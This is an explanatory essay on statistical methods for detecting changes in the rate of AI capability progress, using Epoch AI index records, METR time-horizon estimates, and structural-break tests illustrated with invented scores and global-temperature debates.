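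The analyst can shorten the wait by assuming that the new line starts where the old one ended. The new models' squared distances in time are then measured from the joint instead of from their average date. This makes their sum four times as large, so $\sqrt{12}$ in the formula becomes $\sqrt 3$. The wait to detect the same halving falls to about 7 months, or about five models.

The table applies both versions to several changes. For the time horizon, the scatter is half a doubling, a factor of 1.4. A doubling time of 4 months is a slope of 3 doublings a year and one of 7 months is a slope of 1.7, so $D$ is 1.3. These calculations are illustrative, and optimistic for series this short.

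| Change, with 8 models a year | Months if the new line can start anywhere | Months if it must join the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Index stops rising, or doubles its pace | 7 | 4.5 |
| Index halves its pace | 11 | 7 |
| Index slows down or speeds up by a fifth | 21 | 13 |
| Doubling time goes from 4 months to 7, or from 7 to 4 | 15 | 9 |

Under the formula, a slowdown and a speed-up are equally easy to detect if they change the slope by the same amount. From a starting rate of 15 points a year, a doubling changes the slope by 15 points a year and a halving by only 7.5, so a halving takes longer to detect. If neither has appeared after eight months, that is stronger evidence against a doubling than against a halving.

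With six months of data, a test for a halving would have a power of only 19% if the new line can start anywhere, or 58% if it must join the old one. In the first case, the test would miss even a complete halt about four times in ten. An analyst who finds no significant change after six months has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the pace has halved.

Doubling the number of models released per year from 8 to 16 would shorten an 11-month wait only to 9 months, because the wait is inversely proportional to the cube root of that number. Halving the scatter would shorten it to 7 months, but better testing alone can't achieve that. In the earlier example, using four times as many tasks reduced the scatter only from 2 points to 1.8, which would save less than a month here.

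### Why the real wait is longer

The shorter waits in the last column apply only if scores don't jump at the point where the slope changes. Suppose the pace stays at 15 points a year, but a one-time setback lowers all later scores by 3 points. After seven months, an analyst who forces the new line to join the old one will estimate that the slope has fallen by about 7.6 points a year, roughly half the actual pace. An analyst who can't rule out a jump has to use the longer waits.

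Both columns also assume that the analyst knows the old trend exactly, and this matters most for the joined line. If $T_0$ is the wait with a perfectly known old trend, and the old trend in fact rests on $A$ years of equally noisy and equally frequent models, the same least-squares algebra gives a wait of

$$\frac{1}{T}=\frac{1}{T_0}-\frac{1}{A}$$

The 7-month wait becomes 12 months with 18 months of earlier data, and 9 months with three years. If the earlier data cover less than $T_0$, no amount of later data is enough to detect a change, because the old slope is too uncertain. Epoch AI's WeirdML V2 index has this weakness because it has only one year of earlier data.

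A short period of fast progress also makes a poor baseline. If the time horizon had doubled every 4 months for only two years, a return to 7 months would take about 15 months to detect with a joined line, instead of 9. A speed-up and a slowdown of equal size can therefore take different amounts of time to detect, even with the same test, because one follows a longer steady period than the other.

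Having few models adds further delay. The 1.96 in the calculation applies when the scatter is known, but the analyst has to estimate the scatter from the same few models, which requires a higher limit. For a halving with a free starting point, 18 months of earlier data and this higher limit together raise the wait from 11 months to about 13. If neighbouring models tend to fall on the same side of the trend, each one adds less information. A correlation of 0.3 between each model and the next would by itself raise the wait from 11 months to about 14. An analyst who has to find the date of the change from the data needs an even higher limit.

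### Records, and gaps between records

Most published trends include only models that set a new record, which is a sensible way to keep out small and cheap models. But each record has to beat every earlier model, so the series can never fall. If progress stopped, no new models would enter the series and the fitted line would not change, so the only sign of the stall would be a gap after the last record.

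In early July 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 later that month. They scored 161.1 and 161.6, each about 2 points below the trend. Both were slightly below the record of 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had set in June, so neither entered the record series. When Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September, 84 days had passed without a new record.

To judge whether a gap is unusual, one needs to know how long gaps usually are. Epoch AI's table has 17 record dates from 29 February 2024 to 9 June 2026, which gives 16 gaps with an average of 52 days. If records came at random at that rate, the chance of a gap longer than $x$ days would be

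$$P(\text{gap}>x)=e^{-x/52}$$

This falls to 5% at about 156 days. An 84-day gap would happen 20% of the time.

This calculation assumes that records come at random, with the same chance of a new one every day regardless of how long ago the last one came. That assumption is weak, because developers plan releases months ahead and respond to their rivals, and a model that barely beat the last record is easier to overtake than one that beat it by a wide margin. The gaps are more regular than random ones. Their standard deviation is 25 days, while random gaps with an average of 52 days would have a standard deviation of about 52. With the observed spread, the length that only 5% of gaps exceed would be near 100 days instead of 156. Both figures are uncertain because there are only 16 gaps. The longest gap so far was 104 days.

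A long gap can also follow an unusually good model. GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days after March 2023, according to Epoch AI, and no later record model through June 2026 led for a third as long. GPT-4 scored about 3 points above the line that Epoch AI later fitted to non-reasoning models. That line rises 6 points a year, so GPT-4 was about half a year ahead of it, and much of the gap was the time other developers took to catch up.

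Gaps between records also depend on tiny differences in score. Epoch AI counts any rise as a record, even one well within the error bars. If GPT-5 Pro had scored 0.3 points lower, it would not have been a record, and the gaps before and after it would have merged into one of 103 days. Epoch AI also recalculates all scores as new results come in. In an earlier edition of the index, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.3 points below GPT-5.5 Pro and was not a record. With that ranking, the gap on 1 September would have been 131 days instead of 84.

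The next record's score can help distinguish slower progress from less frequent releases, which the time between records can't do alone. If a late record is on the trend, developers have only released their models further apart, but if it barely beats the previous record, progress has probably slowed. Even so small an improvement takes time to become unusual. A model that barely beat Claude Fable 5 would have stayed inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval until mid-September 2026, 100 days after the last record.

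Record series have the opposite problem when developers release models more often. The best of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck, and the inflation grows with the number of scores. With a scatter of 2 points, the best of four equally capable models scores on average 2.1 points above their common level, and the best of eight scores 2.8 points above. Doubling the number of releases from four to eight thus raises the frontier by almost a point without any improvement in the models.

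Epoch AI dealt with these problems by preparing its data in four ways and checking whether its conclusions held in all of them. It used the records themselves, the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which can include disappointing models, and two daily series made from the records. One daily series carries the best score forward until the next record, and the other connects each record to the next with a straight line. The straight lines keep a busy release schedule from looking like faster progress. Neither daily series adds information, because the more than 800 daily values in each between February 2024 and June 2026 come from only 17 records. Using 800 as the sample size in the standard error formula would give an error about seven times too small.

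### A simulated speed-up

Ho and colleagues reported that detecting a doubling of the pace takes two to three months, which looks hard to reconcile with the longer waits above. Much of the difference comes from how they set up their simulation and what they counted as a detection.

In the simulation, model capability rises along a straight line until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and faster after it. In the example settings, 600 models come out over ten years, capability rises 0.35 units a year before the change, and individual models deviate from the line by 0.05 units. That scatter is about 1.2 points on the ECI's scale, close to the scatter of the real records. The simulation also includes 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rises steadily. Each model is tested on a random quarter of them, and scores below 5% or above 95% are dropped.

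Ho and colleagues then treated the true capabilities as unknown and estimated them from the benchmark scores. They kept mainly the frontier models and fitted two connected lines, letting the fit choose the date of the break. If the second slope divided by the first exceeded a threshold, they counted an acceleration as detected. They did not test whether the difference between the slopes was larger than chance would produce.

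The ECI covers 168 models from 2023 to mid-2026, so 60 models a year is realistic if all releases are counted, but only about seven a year have set records. For these settings, the joined-line formula gives a wait of about 2.4 months with 60 models a year and 4.7 months with 8. A wait of two to three months is therefore plausible when many models have scores and the scatter is small.

Noise had by far the largest effect. When Ho and colleagues raised it from half the baseline to four times the baseline, detection took 4.1 times as long on average. This is close to the factor of $8^{2/3} = 4$ that the formula predicts for an eightfold increase in noise. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did.

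Quadrupling the pace changes the slope three times as much as doubling it, which should halve the wait for detection according to the formula. In the simulations, it made only a slight difference. A likely reason is that many of the early detections were responses to noise and would have occurred whether the true change was large, small or absent.

The false positives support this reading. Their rate averaged 38% but ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of observation. In the invented index, which gains 8 models a year, three months bring only two new models, and the slope between two models a month and a half apart has a standard error of about 23 points a year. If the trend stays at 15 points a year, that slope will still come out at 30 or higher about 25% of the time. With four models over six months, the figure is about 2%. A rule that reports any apparent doubling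 will therefore detect many real doublings within weeks, but it will also report many that never happened. Waiting for more models reduces these false alarms but delays the detection of real doublings.

Estimating the break date from the data makes false alarms more likely, because the best-fitting date may fall just before a run of models that did well by chance. The threshold can also cause the analyst to miss a real change. If the rule requires a doubling and the pace has exactly doubled, the estimated ratio will fall short about half the time, however long the analyst waits.

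Ho and colleagues call their detection method "fairly ad hoc" and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that then need other evidence. Epoch AI's summary of the work mentions the fast detection but not the false positive rate.

The simulation may also make detection look more reliable than it would be with real data. The simulated scatter follows a bell curve, but three of the four tests that Ho and colleagues ran on the real residuals rejected a bell curve. If real models stray far from the trend more often than a bell curve allows, false alarms will be more common. The formula in their appendix also adds noise to capabilities only before the break, which would make the new slope easier to detect, though this may be an error in the write-up.

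A real change may not have a single date, as Epoch AI notes in its summary. If the invented index slowed overnight from 15 to 7.5 points a year, it would be 3.75 points behind its old trend after six months. If it slowed by the same amount gradually over a year, it would be only 0.9 points behind at six months, which is less than half the scatter of a single model.

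## How do you test for a break when its date is unknown?

People usually suspect a change of pace because they see a bend in a plot, and then test for a break where the bend looks sharpest. A sound test has to account for the date being chosen by looking at the data.

In an invented example, a benchmark index has ten quarterly scores: 5, 6, 12, 18, 19, 21, 26, 26, 26, 31. The underlying trend rises 4 points a quarter, from 4 in the first quarter to 20 in the fifth, and then 2 points a quarter, to 30 in the tenth. Every score is within 2 points of this trend. An analyst sees only the scores and has to work out whether the pace changed.

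### A date named in advance

Suppose the analyst had reason to suspect a change after the fifth quarter before seeing any scores. The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, fits one line to the whole series and then two separate lines, one on each side of the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether they fit better by more than scatter would explain. Its statistic is

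$$F=\frac{(E_1-E_2)/k}{E_2/(n-2k)}$$

$E_1$ is the squared error of the single line, meaning the sum of its squared misses, and $E_2$ is the squared error of the two lines together. Each line has $k=2$ coefficients, a height and a slope, and there are $n=10$ scores. The numerator is the improvement per added coefficient, and the denominator measures the scatter that remains. One line leaves a squared error of 40.6 and two lines leave 20, so

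$$F=\frac{(40.6-20)/2}{20/6}=3.09$$

If the pace had never changed, $F$ would exceed 5.14 in 5% of such series and 3.09 in about 12%, so the test does not detect a break. The pace did halve, and the two fitted slopes are exactly 4 and 2, but five scores on each side are too few to rule out chance.

The Chow test assumes that the errors are independent and have the same variance before and after the break date. It tests whether the two lines differ, but it doesn't show whether they differ in slope, level or both.

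### The best of several dates

An analyst with no date in mind can compute $F$ for every possible split. A line fits any two scores perfectly, so each side needs at least three, which leaves five splits.

| Break after quarter | Squared error of two lines | $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.9 | 5.19 |
| 4 | 18.0 | 3.78 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 3.09 |
| 6 | 21.8 | 2.59 |
| 7 | 18.5 | 3.60 |

The best split has an $F$ above the threshold of 5.14, but it is at the wrong date. By chance, the second score fell 2 points below the trend and the fourth 2 points above it. A break after the third quarter fits these deviations well because it lets the second line start almost 4 points above the end of the first. The true date has the second-lowest $F$ in the table.

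The largest of five statistics exceeds 5.14 by chance more often than any one of them does. If the five were independent, at least one would exceed it in 23% of series without a break. They overlap heavily, so the true rate is lower, but it is still above 5%. The Bonferroni correction is a simple and cautious remedy that tests each of the five dates at the 1% level. This raises the threshold to 10.9, well above 5.19.

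The correction is stricter than necessary because it ignores the overlap. Around 1960, the economist Richard Quandt proposed using the largest statistic over all dates, but nobody knew how large it would typically be in a series without a break. The ordinary theory fails because the break date exists only if there is a break. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, derived the distribution of the largest statistic for long series. In a corrigendum, Andrews (2003) recalculated the thresholds with ten times as many simulations and corrected those for models with eight coefficients, because the original thresholds had produced false alarms 8.4% of the time instead of 5%.

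Searching for the break date raises the threshold that $F$ must exceed. In a long series, the threshold for a change in two coefficients is 3.0 if the date is specified in advance. It rises to 5.2 if the analyst searches the middle 40% of the series, 5.9 for the middle 70% and 6.4 for the middle 90%. (Andrews tabulates the statistic on a scale twice as large.)

When quarters 3 to 7 are searched, the largest $F$ for the ten scores just exceeds Andrews's threshold of 5.2. That means little, because in a series this short even a break date named in advance requires an $F$ of 5.14, rather than the 3.0 that applies to a long series. Andrews's calculation also assumes that information about the coefficients accumulates evenly over time, which is not true of a slope. The safest way to get a threshold is to simulate many thousands of straight-line series with the same dates and scatter, find the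 largest $F$ in each, and take the value that only 5% of them exceed. For the ten scores, this threshold must lie between 5.14 and 10.9.

Climatologists face this problem with weather station records, where moving the station or replacing an instrument can shift the readings. In 2002 the statisticians Lund and Reeves showed that the break tests then in use found too many breaks, according to the abstract reproduced by the British Antarctic Survey. *RHTest (0.9)*, a guide to break-finding software from ETCCDI, an international team on climate indices, includes an example in which a jump in 1933 has an $F$ of 6.6. If records showed that the station moved that year, the threshold would be about 4.1. Without such records, the program's threshold is 11.2, so the jump is not statistically significant. A break can therefore be accepted at a much lower $F$ when independent evidence suggests its date.

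### More than one break, and lines that must meet

A series can also change pace several times. A single-break test may then find nothing, for example when a speed-up and a later slowdown leave the first and last parts equally steep. A method by the economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron searches for several breaks at once. A series of 100 points has about 157,000 possible sets of three break dates, but only 5,050 possible segments. A computer can calculate the squared error of each segment once, then combine the segments efficiently to find the set of dates with the lowest total error.

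To choose the number of breaks, the analyst can test for one break, then for a second given the first, and so on, with a higher threshold at each step. The method assumes a minimum length for each segment and returns the number of breaks, their dates with confidence intervals, and a separate line for each segment. It needs a long series, and with two breaks the ten scores have to support three lines with six coefficients. The best two breaks come after quarters 3 and 6 and reduce the squared error from 14.9 with one break to 11.8. The $F$ for adding the second break is only 0.5.

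Segmented regression requires the lines to meet, so the slope can change but the level can't jump. For one kink at date $\tau$, the model is

$$y=a+bt+d\,(t-\tau)_+$$

where $(t-\tau)_+$ is zero before the kink and counts the time since the kink afterwards. The slope is $b$ before the kink and $b+d$ after it. Compared with a single line, a kink at a named date adds only one coefficient, whereas separate lines add two.

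That difference reverses the result for the fifth quarter. The two separate lines happen to meet exactly there, so the joined lines leave the same squared error of 20. With only one added coefficient, $F$ is now 7.21 and the 5% threshold is 5.59. The test detects the halving that the Chow test missed, but only because the analyst assumed, correctly in this case, that the level didn't jump.

When the date is unknown, the analyst also has to search for the kink. *FAQ/Rcpt*, a help page from the Cambridge research unit MRC CBU, does this by trying one position after another. A faster method, by the statistician Vito Muggeo, starts from a guessed date, fits two lines that may have a gap there, and moves the kink to where the lines would cross. It repeats this until the gap disappears.

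On the ten scores, a first guess between quarters 4 and 5 leads to a kink at quarter 4.1, with slopes of 4.5 and 2.1. A first guess between quarters 6 and 7 leads to a kink at quarter 6.5, where the squared error is 21.8, compared with 18.0 at 4.1. Because the method can stop at a kink that is better only than those near it, an analyst should try several starting points. The method returns a date, two slopes and their uncertainties. Here the date is very uncertain, with an approximate 95% range from before quarter 3 to after quarter 8. The kink at 4.1 has an $F$ of 8.8, but the threshold is higher than 5.59 because the analyst searched for the kink, and finding the right threshold would again take simulation.

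### Information criteria and the price of a date

Instead of testing one model against another, an analyst can rank several models by an information criterion, which adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of misfit. With bell-curve errors and $p$ estimated quantities, the two most common criteria are

$$\text{AIC}=n\ln(E/n)+2p,\qquad \text{BIC}=n\ln(E/n)+p\ln n$$

A lower AIC or BIC is better. AIC adds 2 for each estimated quantity, while BIC adds 2.3 with ten scores and 4.6 with a hundred, so using BIC gives fewer breaks than using AIC in long series. The table shows the BIC for five descriptions of the ten scores. The number of estimated quantities, $p$, includes the size of the scatter and counts a searched date as one quantity.

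| Description | Squared error | $p$ | BIC | Forecast for quarter 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line, slope 2.8 | 40.6 | 3 | 20.9 | 43 |
| Two separate lines, slopes 3.5 and 2.1, break after quarter 3 | 14.9 | 6 | 17.8 | 38 |
| Joined lines, slopes 4.5 and 2.1, kink at quarter 4.1 | 18.0 | 5 | 17.4 | 39 |
| One slope of 2.2, with a jump of 5.4 points after quarter 3 | 18.7 | 5 | 17.8 | 39 |
| Smooth curve, slope falling from 4.6 to 1.1 | 21.7 | 4 | 16.9 | 31 |

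BIC prefers all four alternatives to the single line, but it barely separates them from each other.

Analysts commonly count the break date as one quantity, as *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) does when it uses BIC to look for changes in the rate of warming. But the same study gives evidence that a date should carry a larger penalty. In its 54-year series, a test statistic has to exceed 2.0 to detect a change of slope at a named date, but 3.1 if the analyst searched for the date. Squaring these thresholds to put them on the scale of $F$ gives 4.0 and 9.7. The higher figure is close to the 9.5 that a long series requires for a test of four coefficients at a named date. Searching for the date therefore raises the threshold about as much as adding three coefficients.

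With that penalty, the BIC of each of the three models with a searched date rises to about 22, which is worse than the single line's. The smooth curve stays at 16.9 because it has no break date. A version of AIC corrected for small samples ranks the models in much the same way, with 24.0 for the single line, 23.7 for the curve and more than 30 for every model with a break. Information criteria only rank models and don't provide a false positive rate. With ten data points, the ranking depends heavily on how the analyst counts parameters.

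### A probability for every date

Bayesian changepoint models treat the break date as another uncertain quantity. Before seeing the data, the analyst assigns a probability to each possible date, called the prior. The model then gives more weight to dates that fit the data well, producing an updated probability for each date, called the posterior. *Change points of global temperature* (Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell, 2015) used line segments that meet at the breaks, a prior that made all dates equally likely, and very loose priors for the levels and slopes.

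If we fit such a model to the ten scores and allow one kink at any whole quarter from 3 to 7, it gives quarter 4 the highest probability, about 36%. The true date, quarter 5, gets 22%, followed by quarter 7 with 17%, quarter 6 with 15% and quarter 3 with 11%. These probabilities show the uncertainty about the date, which a single best date would leave out, and the slope estimates include that uncertainty too.

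These probabilities assume that there is exactly one kink, and a model with one kink will place it somewhere even in a series that has none. The analyst therefore still has to compare models with different numbers of kinks, as Cahill and colleagues did with another information criterion, DIC. Alternatively, the analyst can assign prior probabilities to the number of kinks, but with few data the answer then depends strongly on those priors and on the prior for the size of the slope change.

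### Errors that persist

All the calculations for the ten scores assume independent errors. If one model's deviation from the trend partly carries over to the next, several models in a row will tend to lie on the same side of the line, and such a run looks like a break. This can easily happen when a developer builds several models on the same base. The simplest description of such errors is

$$\varepsilon_t=\phi\,\varepsilon_{t-1}+z_t$$

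where $\phi$ is the fraction that carries over and $z_t$ is new, independent noise. In a long series this multiplies the variance of an estimated slope by about $(1+\phi)/(1-\phi)$, which is 1.9 for a $\phi$ of 0.3 and 4 for a $\phi$ of 0.6. A test that ignores the persistence uses error bars that are too narrow and reports too many breaks.

Beaulieu and colleagues showed this with HadCRUT, one of the main records of global temperature. When they assumed independent errors and allowed jumps between the trend lines, they found breaks in the 1970s, in 2000 and in 2012. When they allowed for persistence in the errors, no break after the 1970s remained.

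In a short series, persistent errors are hard to tell apart from a real break. Fitting a single line to the ten scores leaves a correlation of 0.32 between neighbouring errors, while fitting two lines with the true break leaves a correlation of −0.35. The first figure could reflect persistent errors around a steady trend or a break that the single line missed. With ten points, such a correlation has a standard error of about 0.3, which is too large to tell which explanation is right. A careful analyst would repeat the test with several plausible values of $\phi$ and report whether it still detects a break.

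### Jumps that look like changes of slope

The ten scores contain no jump, yet a steady slope of 2.2 with one upward jump fits them almost as well as the best kink. Under the jump explanation, the benchmark gained 5.4 points at once after the third quarter, perhaps because the testers changed the software around the models, and progress then continued at the same pace as before. Both explanations give the same forecast for quarter 14, but only the kink implies that the pace was once twice as fast.

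The opposite mistake is also common. If an analyst lets the lines jump but compares only their slopes, the jump can make the slopes look more different than they are. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, examined a claim that global warming slowed after 2001. In HadCRUT data, separate lines before and after that year have slopes that appear significantly different. The Chow test, which also accounts for the jump, gives a p-value of 0.06, meaning that scatter alone would produce an $F$ at least this large 6% of the time. In the record from the US agency NOAA, the p-value is 0.30. When the lines are required to meet, the change in slope doesn't reach even 80% confidence in any of the five records they examined. None of these figures yet accounts for the choice of 2001.

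The choice of model depends on whether the series can jump. Cahill and colleagues require the fitted lines to meet because the oceans store so much heat that the planet's temperature can't jump. A weather station's readings can, and Wang (2008) lists one test for a jump in a series with a constant trend and another for a jump, a change of slope or both. AI benchmark scores can also jump, so an analyst should also fit a model that allows jumps before interpreting a bend as a change in the rate of progress.

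### Curves that look like kinks

If progress slows gradually, a model that fits only straight-line segments will still estimate a break date. Rejecting a single straight line shows that the trend changed, but not that it changed on that date.

The smooth curve in the table is a quadratic, whose slope changes by the same amount every quarter. Comparing it with a straight line gives an $F$ of 6.12 against a threshold of 5.59, so this test also detects the slowdown. It requires no search, which makes it attractive when the date is unknown. (The analyst has to choose it in advance, however. Running every test and reporting whichever one passes is another kind of search.)

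A quadratic is much less useful for estimating the current pace. Its slope in the tenth quarter is 1.1, about half the true value, and the curve peaks around quarter 13 and then falls. It forecasts a score of 31 for quarter 14, when the true trend is at 38. That is the worst forecast of the four models that bend or break, even though the criterion ranked the quadratic first.

The same problem arises with longer series. *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (Foster and Rahmstorf, 2026) fitted both a quadratic and a kink to global temperatures since 1970, after removing some known natural influences. Both models reject a steady trend with more than 98% confidence. But for NASA's record, they give incompatible estimates of the current rate of warming: 0.27°C per decade for the quadratic and 0.36°C for the kink. Straight lines fitted to successive ten-year windows agree better with the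 kink.

### A pause and a surge in global temperature

Researchers have debated changes in the rate of global warming for much longer than changes in the rate of AI progress. The temperature series is longer and better measured, but its yearly noise is large compared with the trend. After the very hot year of 1998, temperatures rose more slowly for over a decade. Risbey (2018) counts more than 200 articles on this "pause" or "hiatus". Most compared a short-term trend with some other trend, and few tested whether the rate of warming had changed.

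Cahill and colleagues looked for changes of slope in four temperature records up to 2014. They found three, around 1912, 1940 and 1970, and none after that. Temperatures in the records had risen by 0.15 to 0.18°C per decade since about 1970. When they tried to fit a fourth change, the model didn't converge.

They also checked whether their method could have found a pause by simulating 100 series in which warming stopped completely in 1998. The method detected a fourth break after that year in 92 of them. This makes a complete stop unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a partial slowdown, and they don't report the method's false positive rate.

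Rahmstorf and colleagues calculated how much the choice of dates mattered. In HadCRUT data, the rate of warming fell from 0.17°C per decade in 1972–2000 to 0.03°C in 2001–2014. If warming had continued at the old rate, a randomly chosen 14-year period would have shown a rate that low less than 2% of the time. That probability doesn't apply to 2001–2014, because the period wasn't chosen at random. In simulations with steady warming from 1972 to 2014, 31% of series contained at least one 14-year period with warming that slow. For GISTEMP, NASA's record, the figure was 73%. For another proposed period, 2000–2012, the GISTEMP figure was 96%.

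By 2023, after another run of hot years, the debate had turned to whether warming had sped up. Beaulieu and colleagues applied the same standard to this claim. They used a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, because testing only for a speed-up after people have noticed one overstates the evidence. In HadCRUT data since 1970, the best-fitting date for a change is 2012, when the rate rises from 0.19 to 0.29°C per decade, an increase of 53%. The test statistic is 1.5, which is too low to be significant even if the date had been chosen in advance, and far below the 3.1 required when the date is found by searching.

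The study then calculated how large the increase would have to be to be statistically significant. A break after 2012 would be significant in data up to 2023 only if the new rate were at least 0.39°C per decade, 107% above the old one. The required increase shrinks as data accumulate. For a surge that began in 2010, the rate would have to rise by 84% to be significant in 2024, by 58% in 2030 and by 39% in 2040. For one that began in 2015, it would have to rise by 133% to be significant in 2024.

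These figures are the smallest estimated changes that would be statistically significant, so the test would detect a true change of that size only about half the time. For 80% power, the 107% figure rises to roughly 137%. A finding of no significant surge in 2023 was therefore compatible with a 50% increase in the rate of warming, and Beaulieu and colleagues say the record is too short to exclude one.

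In all four records the study examined, 2023 was hotter than 99% of the values the steady trend predicted for that year. The test still found no change of slope, because one extreme point at the end of a series gives little evidence of where later points will fall.

Two years later, Foster and Rahmstorf reported a break. Extending the data to 2024 wasn't enough by itself to reach 95% confidence. They then estimated and subtracted the effects of El Niño (a recurring warming of the Pacific), volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output. With this noise removed, all five records show a faster rate from 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence, even after allowing for the search over possible dates. Without the hot years 2023 and 2024, only two of the five reach 95%. The date is close to the one Beaulieu and colleagues had found but couldn't confirm.

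Measuring some of the causes of the scatter separately gave the tests more power, but correcting for those causes adds uncertainty. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but points out that the tests treat the temperature adjustment as exact. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that some of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024 may remain in the data. Robert Lund, a co-author of the 2024 study, was still unsure in March 2026 whether warming had accelerated, according to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

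## Why are the error bars on doubling times so wide, and why do the estimates move?

METR's published estimates of the time horizon's doubling time range from 89 to 212 days. Part of this range comes from fitting different periods, and most of the rest comes from changes in how METR measures horizons. Those changes also altered the results for models METR had already tested. Some of these revisions are as large as the changes in pace that people try to detect.

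The table gives the estimates in days, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Version | Models since 2019 | Models since 2023 | Models since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper, March 2025 | 212 (171–249) | 191, without the shortest tasks | 104, models of 2024 only |
| Later version of the paper | 207 (166–240) | – | 143, models of 2024 only |
| Old task suite, January 2026 | 195.8 (162–223) | 165.3 (129–211) | 108.9 |
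| New task suite, January 2026 | 196.5 | 130.8 (107–161) | 88.6 |

The second row comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revision of the study that introduced the time horizon. The last two rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks. METR gave no intervals for the estimates in the last column. Two of the numbers are easy to misquote. The 129 is the lower end of an interval estimated from the old tasks, not an estimate of the doubling time since 2023, and the 104 is based only on METR's original measurements of 2024 models.

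### The choice of starting date

On the new tasks, moving the start of the series from 2019 to 2024 raises the slope from 1.9 to 4.1 doublings a year. Some of the increase comes from dropping two versions of GPT-4. METR put the one from March 2023 at 3.5 minutes and the one from November 2023 at 3.6. A series that starts in 2023 therefore begins with eight months of almost no growth, and a series that starts in 2024 leaves them out. Finding out whether the pace really changed in 2024 requires a test for a structural break.

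Starting the trend late also leaves few models to fit. METR fitted the new trend to 11 frontier models, at most nine of which date from 2024 or later. Kwa and colleagues had warned in the first version of their paper that no extrapolation from such a short series would be robust. They wrote very short tasks so that they could lengthen the series by testing models as old as GPT-2. Between the two versions, their estimate of the doubling time for 2024 models rose from 104 to 143 days, which lowered the slope from 3.5 to 2.6 doublings a year. The year 2024 was over by then, so this change can only come from remeasuring models or including different ones.

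The growth rate is 1.9 doublings a year over the full series and 4.1 since 2024, a ratio of 2.2. Comparing METR's old headline doubling time of 7 months with the newer 89 days is roughly the same comparison. The ratio combines two changes. On the old tasks, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 multiplies the slope by 1.8. Switching to the new tasks, with a partly different set of models, multiplies it by another 1.23.

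### The same models on different tasks

For the new suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The tasks it removed or changed were mostly confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It also switched to different testing software, then measured 14 models again.

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The slope increased because the early models' horizons fell and the late models' horizons rose. Based only on the March 2023 GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released 29 months apart, the horizon doubled every 6.2 months on the old tasks and every 4.9 months on the new ones.

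The trend since 2019 hardly changed. Its three oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, strongly influence the slope, and METR carried over their old estimates because it couldn't easily rerun them. The newer points fit the same line slightly less well.

The new testing software seems to explain little of this. On the old tasks, it lowered o3's estimate from 94 to 78 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, the results were almost equal.

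METR notes that its new doubling time since 2023 lies inside the old interval, but this is only weak evidence that the two estimates agree. The interval shows how far the estimate might move if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the old tasks are still in the suite, 102 of them unchanged. With so much overlap, chance should have moved the estimate much less than the interval suggests. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a somewhat different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

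### Shared errors and the slope

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by resampling the existing data. METR first draws families of similar tasks at random, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks the same way within each chosen family, and the model's attempts within each task. It fits the success curve again to this sample and calculates a new horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

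Drawing families first accounts for the similarity of tasks within a family. METR also weights each task by the inverse square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The slope can be more certain than the wide error bars on individual models suggest, because many of the errors affect all models alike. Suppose unusually easy tasks make every horizon appear 50% too long. A model with a true horizon of 20 minutes appears to have a 30-minute horizon, and a later model with a true horizon of 160 minutes appears to have a 240-minute one. The true and measured horizons both grow eightfold, which is three doublings.

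The formula for the slope gives the same result. Its weights, $(t_i-\bar t)/S$, add up to zero, so an error that is the same for every model drops out. If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and every pair of models has the same correlation $r$, the standard error of the slope is

$$\text{SE}(\hat b)=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{S}}$$

A correlation of 0.75 between the errors in the models' horizons would halve the standard error of the slope. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between models' success rates across tasks, but much of this arises because long tasks are hard for all the models. After they allowed for task length, the correlation was 0.40. If the horizon errors have that correlation, the standard error falls by 23%.

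However, the correlation isn't the same for every pair of models. GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds depends on tasks that take people a few seconds, while o3's depends on tasks that take hours. If only the long tasks are too easy, the 160-minute model still appears to have a horizon of 240 minutes, but the 20-minute model stays at 20. The gap between them is then 3.6 doublings instead of 3, so if they came out a year apart, the apparent doubling time would be 3.3 months instead of 4.

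Errors shared only by recent models can make the slope less certain than independent errors would. If a dozen models were spread evenly over six years and had independent errors of a factor of 2, the slope's 95% interval would be about ±9%. METR's interval was about ±19%, so either the oldest models have much wider error bars than the newer ones, or errors shared within groups of similar models have changed the slope.

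The bootstrap also leaves out some kinds of uncertainty. It resamples tasks and attempts but not models, so the interval of 107 to 161 days takes the models released since 2023 as given. The bootstrap also assumes that the human times and the shape of the curve are correct. METR's list of models is also incomplete. In mid-2026 its tracker had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warns readers not to treat the list as a record of the most capable models.

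### From a slope to a doubling time

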